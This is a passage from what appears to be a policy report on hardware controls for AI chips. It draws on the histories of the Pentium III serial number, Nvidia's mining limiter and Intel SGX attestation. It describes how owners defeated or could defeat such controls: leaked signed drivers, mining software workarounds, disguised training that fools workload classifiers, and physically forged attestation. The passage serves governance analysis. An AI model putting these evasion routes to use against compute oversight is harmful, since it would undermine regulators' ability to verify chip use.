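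Privacy groups were more worried about honest users, whose real numbers could be used to track them. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, the group's Barry Steinhardt compared the serial number to a Social Security number. Campaigners called for a boycott, using a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

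Some of the criticism was exaggerated. The ACLU's page repeated a newspaper's claim that the chip would send out its number whenever the computer was online. Intel replied that the chip did not transmit anything, and that a website would have to send the computer a program to read the number. But an online shop that required customers to run such a program could have recognised the same computer on every visit, and two shops could have compared their records.

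### An off switch that did not settle the argument

Intel first offered software that would let users turn the number off. After the protests, it changed the default so that users would have to turn the number on. South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips* described Intel as bowing to the protesters. CNNMoney's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reports that Intel then said the switch was not an issue for corporate computers, which angered Junkbusters, one of the groups behind the boycott.

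The switch also did not reliably hide the number. Whenever the processor reset, the number became readable again until Intel's software turned it off. On some computers, waking from sleep reset the processor. The software checked the setting about every 15 seconds, so the number might be readable briefly even though the user had chosen to hide it. Intel acknowledged that a skilled attacker could compromise any software, including its own switch. Many computer makers added a second switch in the machine's start-up settings. Critics would have had less to object to if the chip had kept the number off until the owner turned it on.

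Intel said in its briefing that it was getting a hundred or more queries a day about privacy. In 1994, when far fewer people were online, it had received thousands a day about a flaw in an earlier Pentium. Intel had a reason to play down the protest, but the comparison suggests that a few organised groups with plenty of press coverage mattered more than widespread complaints from customers.

The serial number also caused concern abroad. The Register (1999) reported that in July 1999 China's Ministry of Information Industry warned government agencies about "hidden perils" in the Pentium III and Windows 98. Nobody in Washington had proposed using the number to enforce export controls, and owners could turn it off. The episode suggests that Chinese officials would have distrusted an identifier in Nvidia's chips even without the Chip Security Act, although the bill gave them a much stronger argument.

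### Why Intel dropped it

In April 2000, McCullagh reported in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (2000) that Intel would leave the serial number out of its next processor, codenamed Willamette, hoping to avoid another privacy campaign. An Intel source said the design also lacked other security features. In May, Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) confirmed that the number would be left out.

An Intel spokesman quoted in The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) denied that pressure from privacy groups had made Intel drop the feature, but then admitted to "an element of negativity". Another said that security companies had never adopted it. Microsoft had not used the number and did not know of any software company that had.

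These explanations fit together. Consumer computers often shipped with the serial number turned off, so software companies could not rely on it, and Schneier's objection meant that they could not trust it even when it was on. Distrust therefore made the number less useful, and with so few users Intel had little reason to endure another campaign. The decision seems to have been sudden, since Intel had posted a paper praising the number's benefits less than two weeks before announcing its removal.

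### How much to blame on scope, secrecy, control and the flaw

Clipper ran into trouble in large part because of its scope. It could not achieve its aim unless nearly everyone used it, so even people who never intended to buy one had reason to object. The Pentium III serial number had about the smallest scope a chip feature can have, but it still drew opposition because the campaign against it focused on what websites might later do with the number.

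Secrecy hurt Clipper somewhat, especially among cryptographers, who were best able to vouch for it. Publishing the Skipjack algorithm would have answered their technical doubts but not the objection to police access. Intel openly explained what its serial number did and how the switch worked, but the protests continued.

The main problem in both cases was who controlled the feature. A Clipper customer could refuse to buy the device but could not use it without the government having a copy of the key. A Pentium III owner could turn the serial number off, but Intel had first left it on by default. Intel changed the default after protests, which showed that protest worked but also that Intel could change it again.

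The technical flaws probably mattered least. Opposition to Clipper was already widespread a year before Blaze's finding became public. The serial number was weak proof of identity, but this hurt it mainly by discouraging companies from using it. Neither feature had much credibility to begin with, so neither case is a good test of how well credibility survives a flaw.

### Device identity returned, and key escrow stayed contested

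When Intel announced the end of the serial number, it recommended the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group it belonged to. That work led to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is now standard in PCs and often built into the main processor. A TPM lets a PC perform attestation, so in principle it could support more reliable tracking than the serial number did.

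| | Clipper | Pentium III serial number | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Private calls that police can decrypt | Tracking company computers and checking online customers | Protecting the owner's keys and checking start-up software |
| Consent | Voluntary, but with escrow in every device | On at first, then off by default | Optional on early PCs, required by Windows 11 |
| Control | Government agencies hold copies of the keys | Any program can read the number while it is on | The secret key stays in the module, and separate keys can sign for different services |

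The TPM gave owners something they wanted, such as protection for their disk encryption key, and did not give every website the same number to read. These differences probably helped, but it also helped that by the 2000s people were used to websites recognising them by other means. Microsoft made a TPM an official requirement only with Windows 11 in 2021, when most new PCs already had one. The serial number's failure evidently did not deter computer makers from device identity for long.

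Governments have had less success reviving access to encrypted messages. Jarvis and Martin describe a suggestion by British officials that messaging companies could silently add a government user to a private chat, and proposals to scan images on people's phones for child abuse material. Both failed after objections from civil rights groups and companies. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then reportedly got in with outside help before the court decided.

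The NSA also sought access in secret. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption, and The New York Times reported that the agency had engineered a flaw in an international standard. Jarvis and Martin think that losing the public argument in the 1990s may have encouraged the secret effort, but do not claim to have proof. A foreign buyer who remembers those reports has reason to doubt even a true American assurance that a chip has no hidden controls.

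How much the police lost when Clipper failed is unclear. Blaze noted in 2011 that investigators had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 reported wiretaps, and that it had not kept them from the evidence in any of those cases. Ten years later, Baker told Jarvis and Martin that criminals and terrorists were now misusing strong encryption as the NSA had predicted, and that the public was only beginning to feel the consequences.

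## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that slowed down when it detected that it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia later used the name Lite Hash Rate for cards with this limit. Unlike Clipper and the Pentium III serial number, the limiter restricted what a processor could compute. Sealed chips that would cap AI training have not been built, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms for AI as still largely policy proposals. The mining limiter is therefore a rare example of a workload limit in a product that customers could buy and test.

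Nvidia's limiter was an ambitious start in that the product itself enforced the rule. But the enforcement was very mild, because it halved the speed of one algorithm and didn't affect anything else.

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

At that time, miners earned new Ethereum coins by using graphics cards to compute hashes, by trial and error, until one met a target. They measured a card's speed in megahashes, or millions of hashes, per second (MH/s). According to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021), one high-end gaming card could earn about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, which left gamers with empty shelves and high prices.

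Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for Nvidia's RTX 3060, the software that connects the card to the operating system, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around half. Nvidia would also sell separate mining cards that could not display graphics.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limiter, which was meant to steer miners towards another product rather than stop mining. When an earlier mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones. Miners could not resell cards without display outputs to gamers in this way, and Nvidia could charge miners a different price for them. In a 2022 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission said senior managers during the earlier boom had wanted to capture miners' demand while protecting the supply for gamers.

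### Recognising the work

A workload limit must be hard for owners to remove, and it must also detect when it should apply. Billy Tallis, commenting on Smith and Cutress's article, thought detection was the harder problem. A company that wants to stop customers from running a processor above its rated speed can measure the speed, but Nvidia had to work out what a piece of software was trying to do. Tallis compared this to building an antivirus program into the driver, and he expected the limiter to slow some software that wasn't mining cryptocurrency.

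Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explains that its speed depends on memory bandwidth and that it consists almost entirely of reading data from random places in memory. Games and most other computing do not have this pattern. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything except mining.

Miners also could not easily disguise the work by changing the algorithm. Another reader replied to Tallis that a cryptocurrency is far less adaptable than a virus, because changing the algorithm splits the currency in two. A miner who computed something different from what the rest of the network expected would earn nothing. But the limiter's precision also made its coverage narrow, since miners could still mine many other currencies at full speed.

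### A "secure handshake" and a mistaken release

Nvidia at first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes Nvidia's later, fuller statement, which describes a "secure handshake" between the driver, the firmware and the silicon. The card checked signatures to confirm that its driver and firmware came from Nvidia, but those checks could not establish that Nvidia had put the right code in them.

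In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit by releasing a developer driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiting code. Notebookcheck reported that the card's mining speed rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

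According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, which the cards accepted, and no expiry date. The damage was partial because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. A month earlier, Smith and Cutress had warned that a single compromised driver, which they expected to come from miners rather than Nvidia, could remove the mining limit from every RTX 3060.

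### Revised cards and the recovery of speed

In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 whose firmware did not work with older drivers. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Cards of those three models that people already owned had no limit and kept their full speed, so Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the new cards' boxes and in shops' listings.

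The revision worked at first. TechPowerUp reported a test in which the new RTX 3060 mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, while the original had begun at 40 MH/s and then slowed. Games ran as fast as before.

Mining software then recovered the lost speed in stages. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported the first large gain in August, from 50 per cent of full speed to between 68 and 70. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) gives consistent figures for one card. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit from almost every affected model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed the result in its own test.

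| Date | Event | Card | Speed before (MH/s) | Speed after (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's mistaken driver | RTX 3060 | 25 | 45–50 |
| August 2021 | Partial recovery | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | Full recovery | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108–110 |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | 103 |

The starting speed of 77 MH/s in May 2022 was already about 70 per cent of full speed, so it probably includes the earlier partial recovery. Two models with a newer version of the limiter stayed restricted a little longer, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports that they soon reached 90 per cent of full speed.

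The limiter still reduced miners' output. Suppose someone bought an RTX 3060 Ti in late May 2021, used each improved workaround as soon as it appeared and stopped when Ethereum mining ended in mid-September 2022. The card would have run at 50 per cent of full speed for almost three months, at 70 per cent for about nine and at full speed for the last four. Over the whole period it would have done about three-quarters of the work of an unlimited card. The limiter therefore did respectably as a way to make the cards less attractive to miners, although it fell well short of Nvidia's claim that it was unhackable.

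### Did gamers benefit?

Halving a card's mining speed does not make mining unprofitable when profits are high. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unlimited RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day. At its list price of $329, the card would have paid for itself in 66 days, or in 132 days if the limit halved the profit. Many miners would still have accepted that. Broekhuijsen, in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*, estimated even higher daily earnings for a limited card.

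Miners did buy limited cards. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* relays interviews with several miners. One, who owned about 95 GPUs, called the limiter "pointless". Another bought nearly 30 limited cards because more of them were available, and a third used limited cards to mine a different currency. NiceHash said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", but it makes its money from mining and was working to defeat the limit.

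These interviews are weak evidence about miners in general, because any miner deterred by the limiter would have had no limited cards to discuss. The limiter may have had some effect, since the third miner bought limited cards only after resellers had taken the unlimited ones. This suggests that buyers preferred cards without the limit when they could get them.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called cards with the limiter a very effective way to ease gamers' shortages, according to ForkLog. But in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia acknowledged "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs, even though nearly all its current desktop gaming cards had the limiter by then. The company could count its shipments but couldn't tell how many of those cards ended up with miners.

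There is no sign that the separate mining cards absorbed the demand for long. Their revenue fell to $24 million in the quarter that ended in January 2022, from more than $100 million in some earlier quarters, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*. The cards were poor value from the start. The fastest reached 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the limiter reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts, and a miner could later sell the RTX 3080 to a gamer.

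Card prices are also poor evidence of whether the limiter worked. They were already dropping when NiceHash defeated it in May 2022, and some cards sold at or below their recommended price. By then an RTX 3080 Ti made only about $3.50 a day from mining and would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, a method of confirming transactions without mining, and the workload that the limiter detected disappeared from its network. Cards became easier to buy as mining became less profitable, and nobody can separate the limiter's effect, if any, from that much larger change.

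Nvidia removed the limiter in an October 2022 driver update. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the driver's release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that mining speed returned in a test on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency whose algorithm is nearly identical to Ethereum's. Mining Ethereum Classic still lost money at that year's energy prices.

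### What the failures did to Nvidia's reputation

The March 2021 driver embarrassed Nvidia mainly because of what the company had claimed a few weeks earlier. Wccftech joked that the secure handshake had become a "pinky promise", and some readers of Smith's article suspected that Nvidia had released the driver on purpose to sell cards to miners. No evidence supports that suspicion, but a company that profits from the customers it restricts can expect it. Years later, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* still called the limiter a "fiasco".

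Despite the mockery, Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models two months after the mistaken release, and its gaming revenue for the financial year rose by 61 per cent. Nvidia could continue because it needed nobody else's consent and gamers had few alternatives during a shortage. A chipmaker whose limiter had to satisfy a foreign government would not have that freedom.

It is unclear whether the failure discouraged later limiters, because the end of Ethereum mining removed the reason for them. The Tom's Hardware article reports a forum user's unconfirmed claim that the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, slows both mining and AI work. If the claim is true, Nvidia had not given up on limiters.

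### What carries over to AI chips

Recognising AI training is harder than recognising Ethereum mining. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built from chips' own readings was right only 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest disguised work. It also mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. An inspector could look into those cases, but a limiter would act on them immediately. If the same error rate applied to 10,000 chips serving a chatbot, the limiter would wrongly slow about 300 of them.

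Readings from outside the chip are harder for its owner to falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Detection was less reliable when they disguised the training, but the disguises slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. If developers can evade detection only by accepting that slowdown, detection still works as a partial limit, much as the mining limiter did after August 2021. Such a limit might be useful in a race between companies, but it would not keep a patient developer from finishing a forbidden model.

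AI developers can also change their work far more than miners could. Ethereum's network rejected mining results that weren't computed by its prescribed method, whereas a training program can use any method that produces a useful model. Nvidia wanted to slow all Ethereum mining, but most proposed rules would allow most training and forbid only runs above a certain size. A chip enforcing such a rule would have to determine the size of the whole run, even if it could correctly recognise training.

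The recogniser would therefore need regular updates as chips and training methods changed, and every update would give the maker another chance to release the wrong file. A signed firmware image that lacked the limits could remove them from every AI chip that accepted it, as driver 470.05 did for the RTX 3060. Owners could keep using the faulty version unless it had an expiry date, as FlexHEG's firmware would. Without new chip hardware, Nvidia could also have signed its test software with a separate key that cards on sale did not accept, or required a second team to run a mining program on each release before signing it.

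Other parts of the limiter's history apply less well to AI chips. Nvidia sold a consumer product to people it could not identify, and no law required the limiter. Miners who removed it risked at most a faulty card, and Nvidia could drop the limiter as soon as it stopped being useful. Owners of large AI clusters are fewer and easier to find, so a government could fine them for using withdrawn firmware and send inspectors to check which version their chips were running.

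The mining limiter's failures also became public quickly. Technology journalists tested the mistakenly released driver within days, and the companies that defeated the limit advertised their software to attract customers. A state that obtained an unrestricted firmware image for AI chips would have no such reason to reveal it.

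## Intel SGX: attestation that was broken and repaired

After Nvidia mistakenly released a driver without its mining limit, it could not make its cards refuse that driver. Intel planned for such mistakes in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment it introduced in 2015. A processor with SGX can prove to an outsider which software it is protecting, and the proof includes a version number, so the outsider can reject processors with known flaws. Researchers have broken SGX repeatedly since 2018, but Intel has kept repairing it and still supports it in server processors.

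### What Intel promised

SGX lets a program set aside a protected area of memory called an enclave. According to Wikipedia's *Software Guard Extensions*, the processor encrypts the enclave's contents so that other software cannot read them, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud company's virtual machines. In the Intel slides *SGX TCB Recovery*, Anati (2016) wrote that attestation should prove that the enclave has the proper content, software version, hardware version and signer, and that it is running in the proper mode.

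Intel was therefore promising secrecy, integrity (nobody can alter the enclave's work) and truthful attestation. Truthful attestation depends on secrecy, because the key that signs the statements is a secret inside the processor.

On home computers, SGX enforced copy protection against the computer's owner. In the cloud, it protected customers' data from the company that owned the servers. A chip regulator's problem is closer to copy protection.

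### Which promises failed

In 2018 researchers disclosed the Foreshadow flaw, which broke both secrecy and attestation by exposing enclaves' secrets, including attestation keys. The following year, other researchers broke integrity by corrupting the work inside an enclave. Secrecy failed again in 2022 and 2023, and Intel and the researchers kept the 2023 flaw confidential for almost a year before disclosing it. *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security* (Maruccia, 2023) reported five more SGX vulnerabilities announced on a single day in February 2023.

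By then Intel had dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, beginning with the 11th generation of its Core line. HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) relays an official explanation that the reasons were commercial. Intel also expanded SGX on its server chips, which serve its most demanding customers, and this suggests that the flaws had not made it lose faith in the design. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reported that Intel brought SGX to its main server line, Xeon Scalable, for the first time with the third generation, and allowed larger enclaves. With the fourth generation, Intel enlarged the enclaves again on most models, according to Kovacs, and added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine.

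### How Intel repairs attestation

Anati's slides on recovery date from 2016, before the run of published flaws began. The "TCB" in their title stands for trusted computing base, meaning everything that has to work properly for SGX to keep its promises. Intel can change some of this through software and some through the processor's firmware, but the processor's logic is permanent. A repair usually goes like this:

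1. Researchers report a flaw to Intel privately. Intel prepares a correction and later announces the flaw and the correction together.
2. The machine's owner installs the correction. Some corrections work while the machine is running. Others require new start-up firmware from the machine's manufacturer and a restart.
3. The processor's attestation now contains a higher security version number, as Intel (2021) explains. The processor also derives new attestation keys for the new version, so a key that someone stole through the old flaw cannot sign for the repaired version.
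4. Intel signs and publishes a new list of which versions are current and which have known flaws.
5. The verifier compares the machine's version with the list. The result might be "up to date", "out of date" or a warning about a risky setting. Whoever relies on the result then decides whether to trust the machine.

These repairs have become routine. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists 24 disclosures between February 2024 and February 2026, in five rounds about six months apart. Third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, which have SGX but not TDX, needed corrections for 4 of the 24. Fourth-generation processors, which have both, needed corrections for 16, and half of those were to TDX's own software module. This difference is consistent with the idea that a feature that protects more also has more to repair, but the two generations differ in other ways, and researchers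 may have examined the newer one more closely.

Even a fully updated machine gets a warning that its software needs hardening if it is affected by a flaw that also requires changes to the program inside the enclave. Intel's data does not let a verifier assess whether the program's developer has made those changes, so the verifier has to find out some other way.

### Who makes owners install the repair

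If every verifier rejected old versions on the day Intel disclosed a flaw, they would shut out many uncompromised machines. Intel therefore recommends considering a grace period, and it publishes each new list twice. Verifiers that request the "early" list get it on the day of disclosure. Those that request the "standard" list, or don't specify, get it 12 months later. Intel says it does this to give customers more choice and flexibility.

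The standard list does not require the February 2026 corrections until 10 February 2027, so a verifier that uses Intel's default settings in December 2026 still accepts machines without them.

This does little harm if owners want their machines to be secure. But an owner who wants to exploit the flaws can wait until the last permitted day to update. Since Intel has disclosed new flaws about every six months, such an owner could often run a machine with a publicly known flaw and still pass the default check. A chip regulator would have to use the early list and accept that some honest owners would fail the check at first.

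For a time, verifiers could not tell which of Intel's signed lists they had, because several were valid at once (Beekman 2025, *Act now*). This mattered little when the lists were at most six weeks apart, but Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months after the March 2024 round and for 12 months after the November 2024 round. A cloud company could have given its customers an old list and put off its updates for a year without their noticing. Beekman's company, Fortanix, which sells products based on this technology, reported the problem in September 2024. Intel fixed it the following April by publishing signed numbers that verifiers can use to tell the lists apart.

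Intel made the opposite mistake in May 2025. According to Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel's new list required a start-up firmware update for one flaw when a simpler correction should have been enough. Some properly repaired machines therefore did not get the best attestation result. A customer could ignore the wrong result once Intel had admitted the error, but under a licensing scheme the same error might have stopped lawful work.

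### Where the repairs stop working

The repair cycle depends on Intel being able to fix the flaw and accepting that as its job. In September and October 2025, university researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel processors and forge the processors' attestations. One team extended its attack to AMD's equivalent and to Nvidia's GPU attestation.

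The GPU result follows from Nvidia's requirement that the host processor have its own trusted execution environment. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the protected virtual machine on this processor is the "trust anchor" for the GPU's protection. The weakness was in the host, not in the key fused into Nvidia's chip. But a service that relies on GPU attestation, such as Fleet Intelligence, cannot assume that a genuine reply from the GPU is reliable evidence about the rest of the machine.

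Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was not meant to withstand such attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It added that an optional integrity feature on newer processors gives additional protection against one of the attacks. Intel kept this position after the later findings, in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise called physical attacks out of scope and announced no plans for a fix.

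A vendor can still choose to fix a flaw it considers out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence. But the 2025 findings against Intel concerned the memory encryption hardware, which firmware cannot replace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. It also reports that a forged statement passed Intel's check with the highest result, "up to date". Stricter checks of version numbers would therefore not have caught the forgery.

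If a key is stolen through an old firmware flaw, the next firmware version stops the thief from using it to sign as a repaired machine. But a thief who takes a key from a fully updated processor can sign as that processor until a verifier learns of the theft. Elod, a customer, asked on Intel's forum how to recover from this (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*) and had received no reply there by late November 2025. Elod pointed out that a thief could take the key months or years before a second-hand processor reached its new owner, so locking the server room afterwards would not be enough.

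An owner can reset the processor to give it a new identity, but a dishonest owner would keep the stolen key. A regulator that suspected an AI chip's owner of taking the key therefore could not rely on the next firmware update to restore trust in the chip.

### Intel's response in 2026

Intel has since tried to help customers find out who controls a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, the cloud company or a fleet manager, rather than Intel. A verifier compares the machine's identity in this statement with the identity in its attestation. If they match, the customer knows the attestation came from, say, a machine belonging to the cloud company the customer hired, and can decide whether that company's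 physical security is good enough.

The July 2026 draft has no built-in way to withdraw an ownership statement, so it relies on an expiry date. It recommends short periods, perhaps tied to Intel's security updates, but Intel's tool uses five years by default. If a cloud company sold a server in the second year, the statement that it owned the machine could remain valid for another three years. Intel released the first version of the tool in 2026, and Benny_Intel says that it extracts machine identities and that the signing of ownership statements will come later.

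These statements would be less useful for regulating AI chips, because the regulator suspects the owner. A signed statement that a company controls 10,000 chips does not show that the company has not tampered with them. Such statements could still help a regulator build a registry, decide whom to visit, or notice that a chip sold to one company was now in another's possession.

### How much a break should lower trust

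Suppose an observer is 80 per cent confident that a design is sound, meaning that its flaws are rare and its maker can fix them. The observer expects a 10 per cent chance of a public break within some period if the design is sound, and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. If a break then occurs, the probability that the design is sound becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40 per cent

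One break has halved the observer's confidence, even though sound designs sometimes break too. What the maker does next is also evidence. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a prompt and complete repair if the design is sound, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not:

| What the observer has seen | Belief that the design is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| The period passes without a public break | 90% |
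| A public break | 40% |
| A public break, then a prompt and complete repair | 67% |
| A public break and no such repair | 9% |

These inputs are invented, but they show why a good repair process is valuable and why it does not fully restore trust. The quiet period is also weaker evidence if hardly anyone was looking for flaws. An observer who thought a break had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public either way would learn nothing from the silence and stay at 80 per cent.

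Suppose the maker adds a location check that depends on the same root of trust, and the observer is 90 per cent confident in the check's other parts. Before the break, the observer would have put the chance that the whole feature was sound at 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). After the break and before any repair, the chance is 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9). If the check used an independent design in which the observer had the same initial confidence, the chance would still be 72 per cent.

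Designs are rarely identical or fully independent. If the observer sees an even chance that a second root shares the first one's weaknesses, and otherwise assumes the two have nothing in common, confidence in the second root falls from 80 to 60 per cent. SGX and TDX are close to the identical end of this range because, as Beekman explains, both ultimately depend on the same Intel root certificate. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Ansari says Petrie and colleagues recommended for the guarantee processor in a sealed AI chip, might be at the independent end.

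Attestation designs from different makers can share a weakness. AMD has its own keys and hardware, but the 2025 findings affected it too, because AMD had also left physical attacks out of scope. In 2026 researchers forged AMD's attestation again, this time without physical access, as Tom's Hardware reported. A government that wanted a fallback for a broken feature would need one that did not depend on the assumption that failed. For example, if the first chip failed because its owner opened the case, a second chip that also left physical attacks out of scope would offer little protection.

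The calculation also depends on what Intel promised. Someone who had read its 2021 statement would have expected physical attacks to succeed eventually, whether or not SGX did what Intel claimed. For that reader, the 2025 findings were little evidence against the design, though they confirmed that it was unsuitable for use against the machine's owner. The findings did refute the broader belief that attestation proves a machine is intact wherever it is.

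### Why customers stayed

Intel's claims were modest in some respects. It planned for recovery from early on, and it excluded physical attacks years before the 2025 findings. But many customers apparently overlooked these limits. Several blockchain networks had relied on attestation to let strangers join with their own machines, a risk that Intel's exclusion should have warned them about.

Other safeguards probably explain more. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company also relies on the company's guards, contracts and reputation, so an attacker would need more than a forged attestation. After reviewing TDX and finding several flaws, Google concluded that the technology needed repeated refinement and complementary security controls. After researchers attacked Secret Labs' network in 2025, the company told customers they did not need to act because physical access was essentially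 impossible in its cloud environments. It also joined other companies in a scheme called Proof of Cloud, in which operators check that each other's servers are in secure data centres, initially through in-person inspections.

The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so. Those networks kept the hardware but relied on it to prove less. This evidence covers only networks that published a response, so it would not include a customer who quietly abandoned SGX.

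Customers also had few alternatives. AMD's product had the same physical limits, and according to the essay, hardware that needs no trusted operator is years away. Intel reported in 2022 that data-centre customers had moved to a form of attestation that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's services. It has since discontinued the older method. Customers can now run their own verifiers, although the certificates still trace back to Intel.

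Customers seem to have stayed with SGX more because they had other safeguards and lacked alternatives than because they trusted it. A domestic regulator could reproduce those safeguards through inspections and fines. Two rival states would find this harder, because neither would accept the other's guards as a substitute for a secure chip. Each would need the right to send its own inspectors, or at least to place its own seals on the machines.
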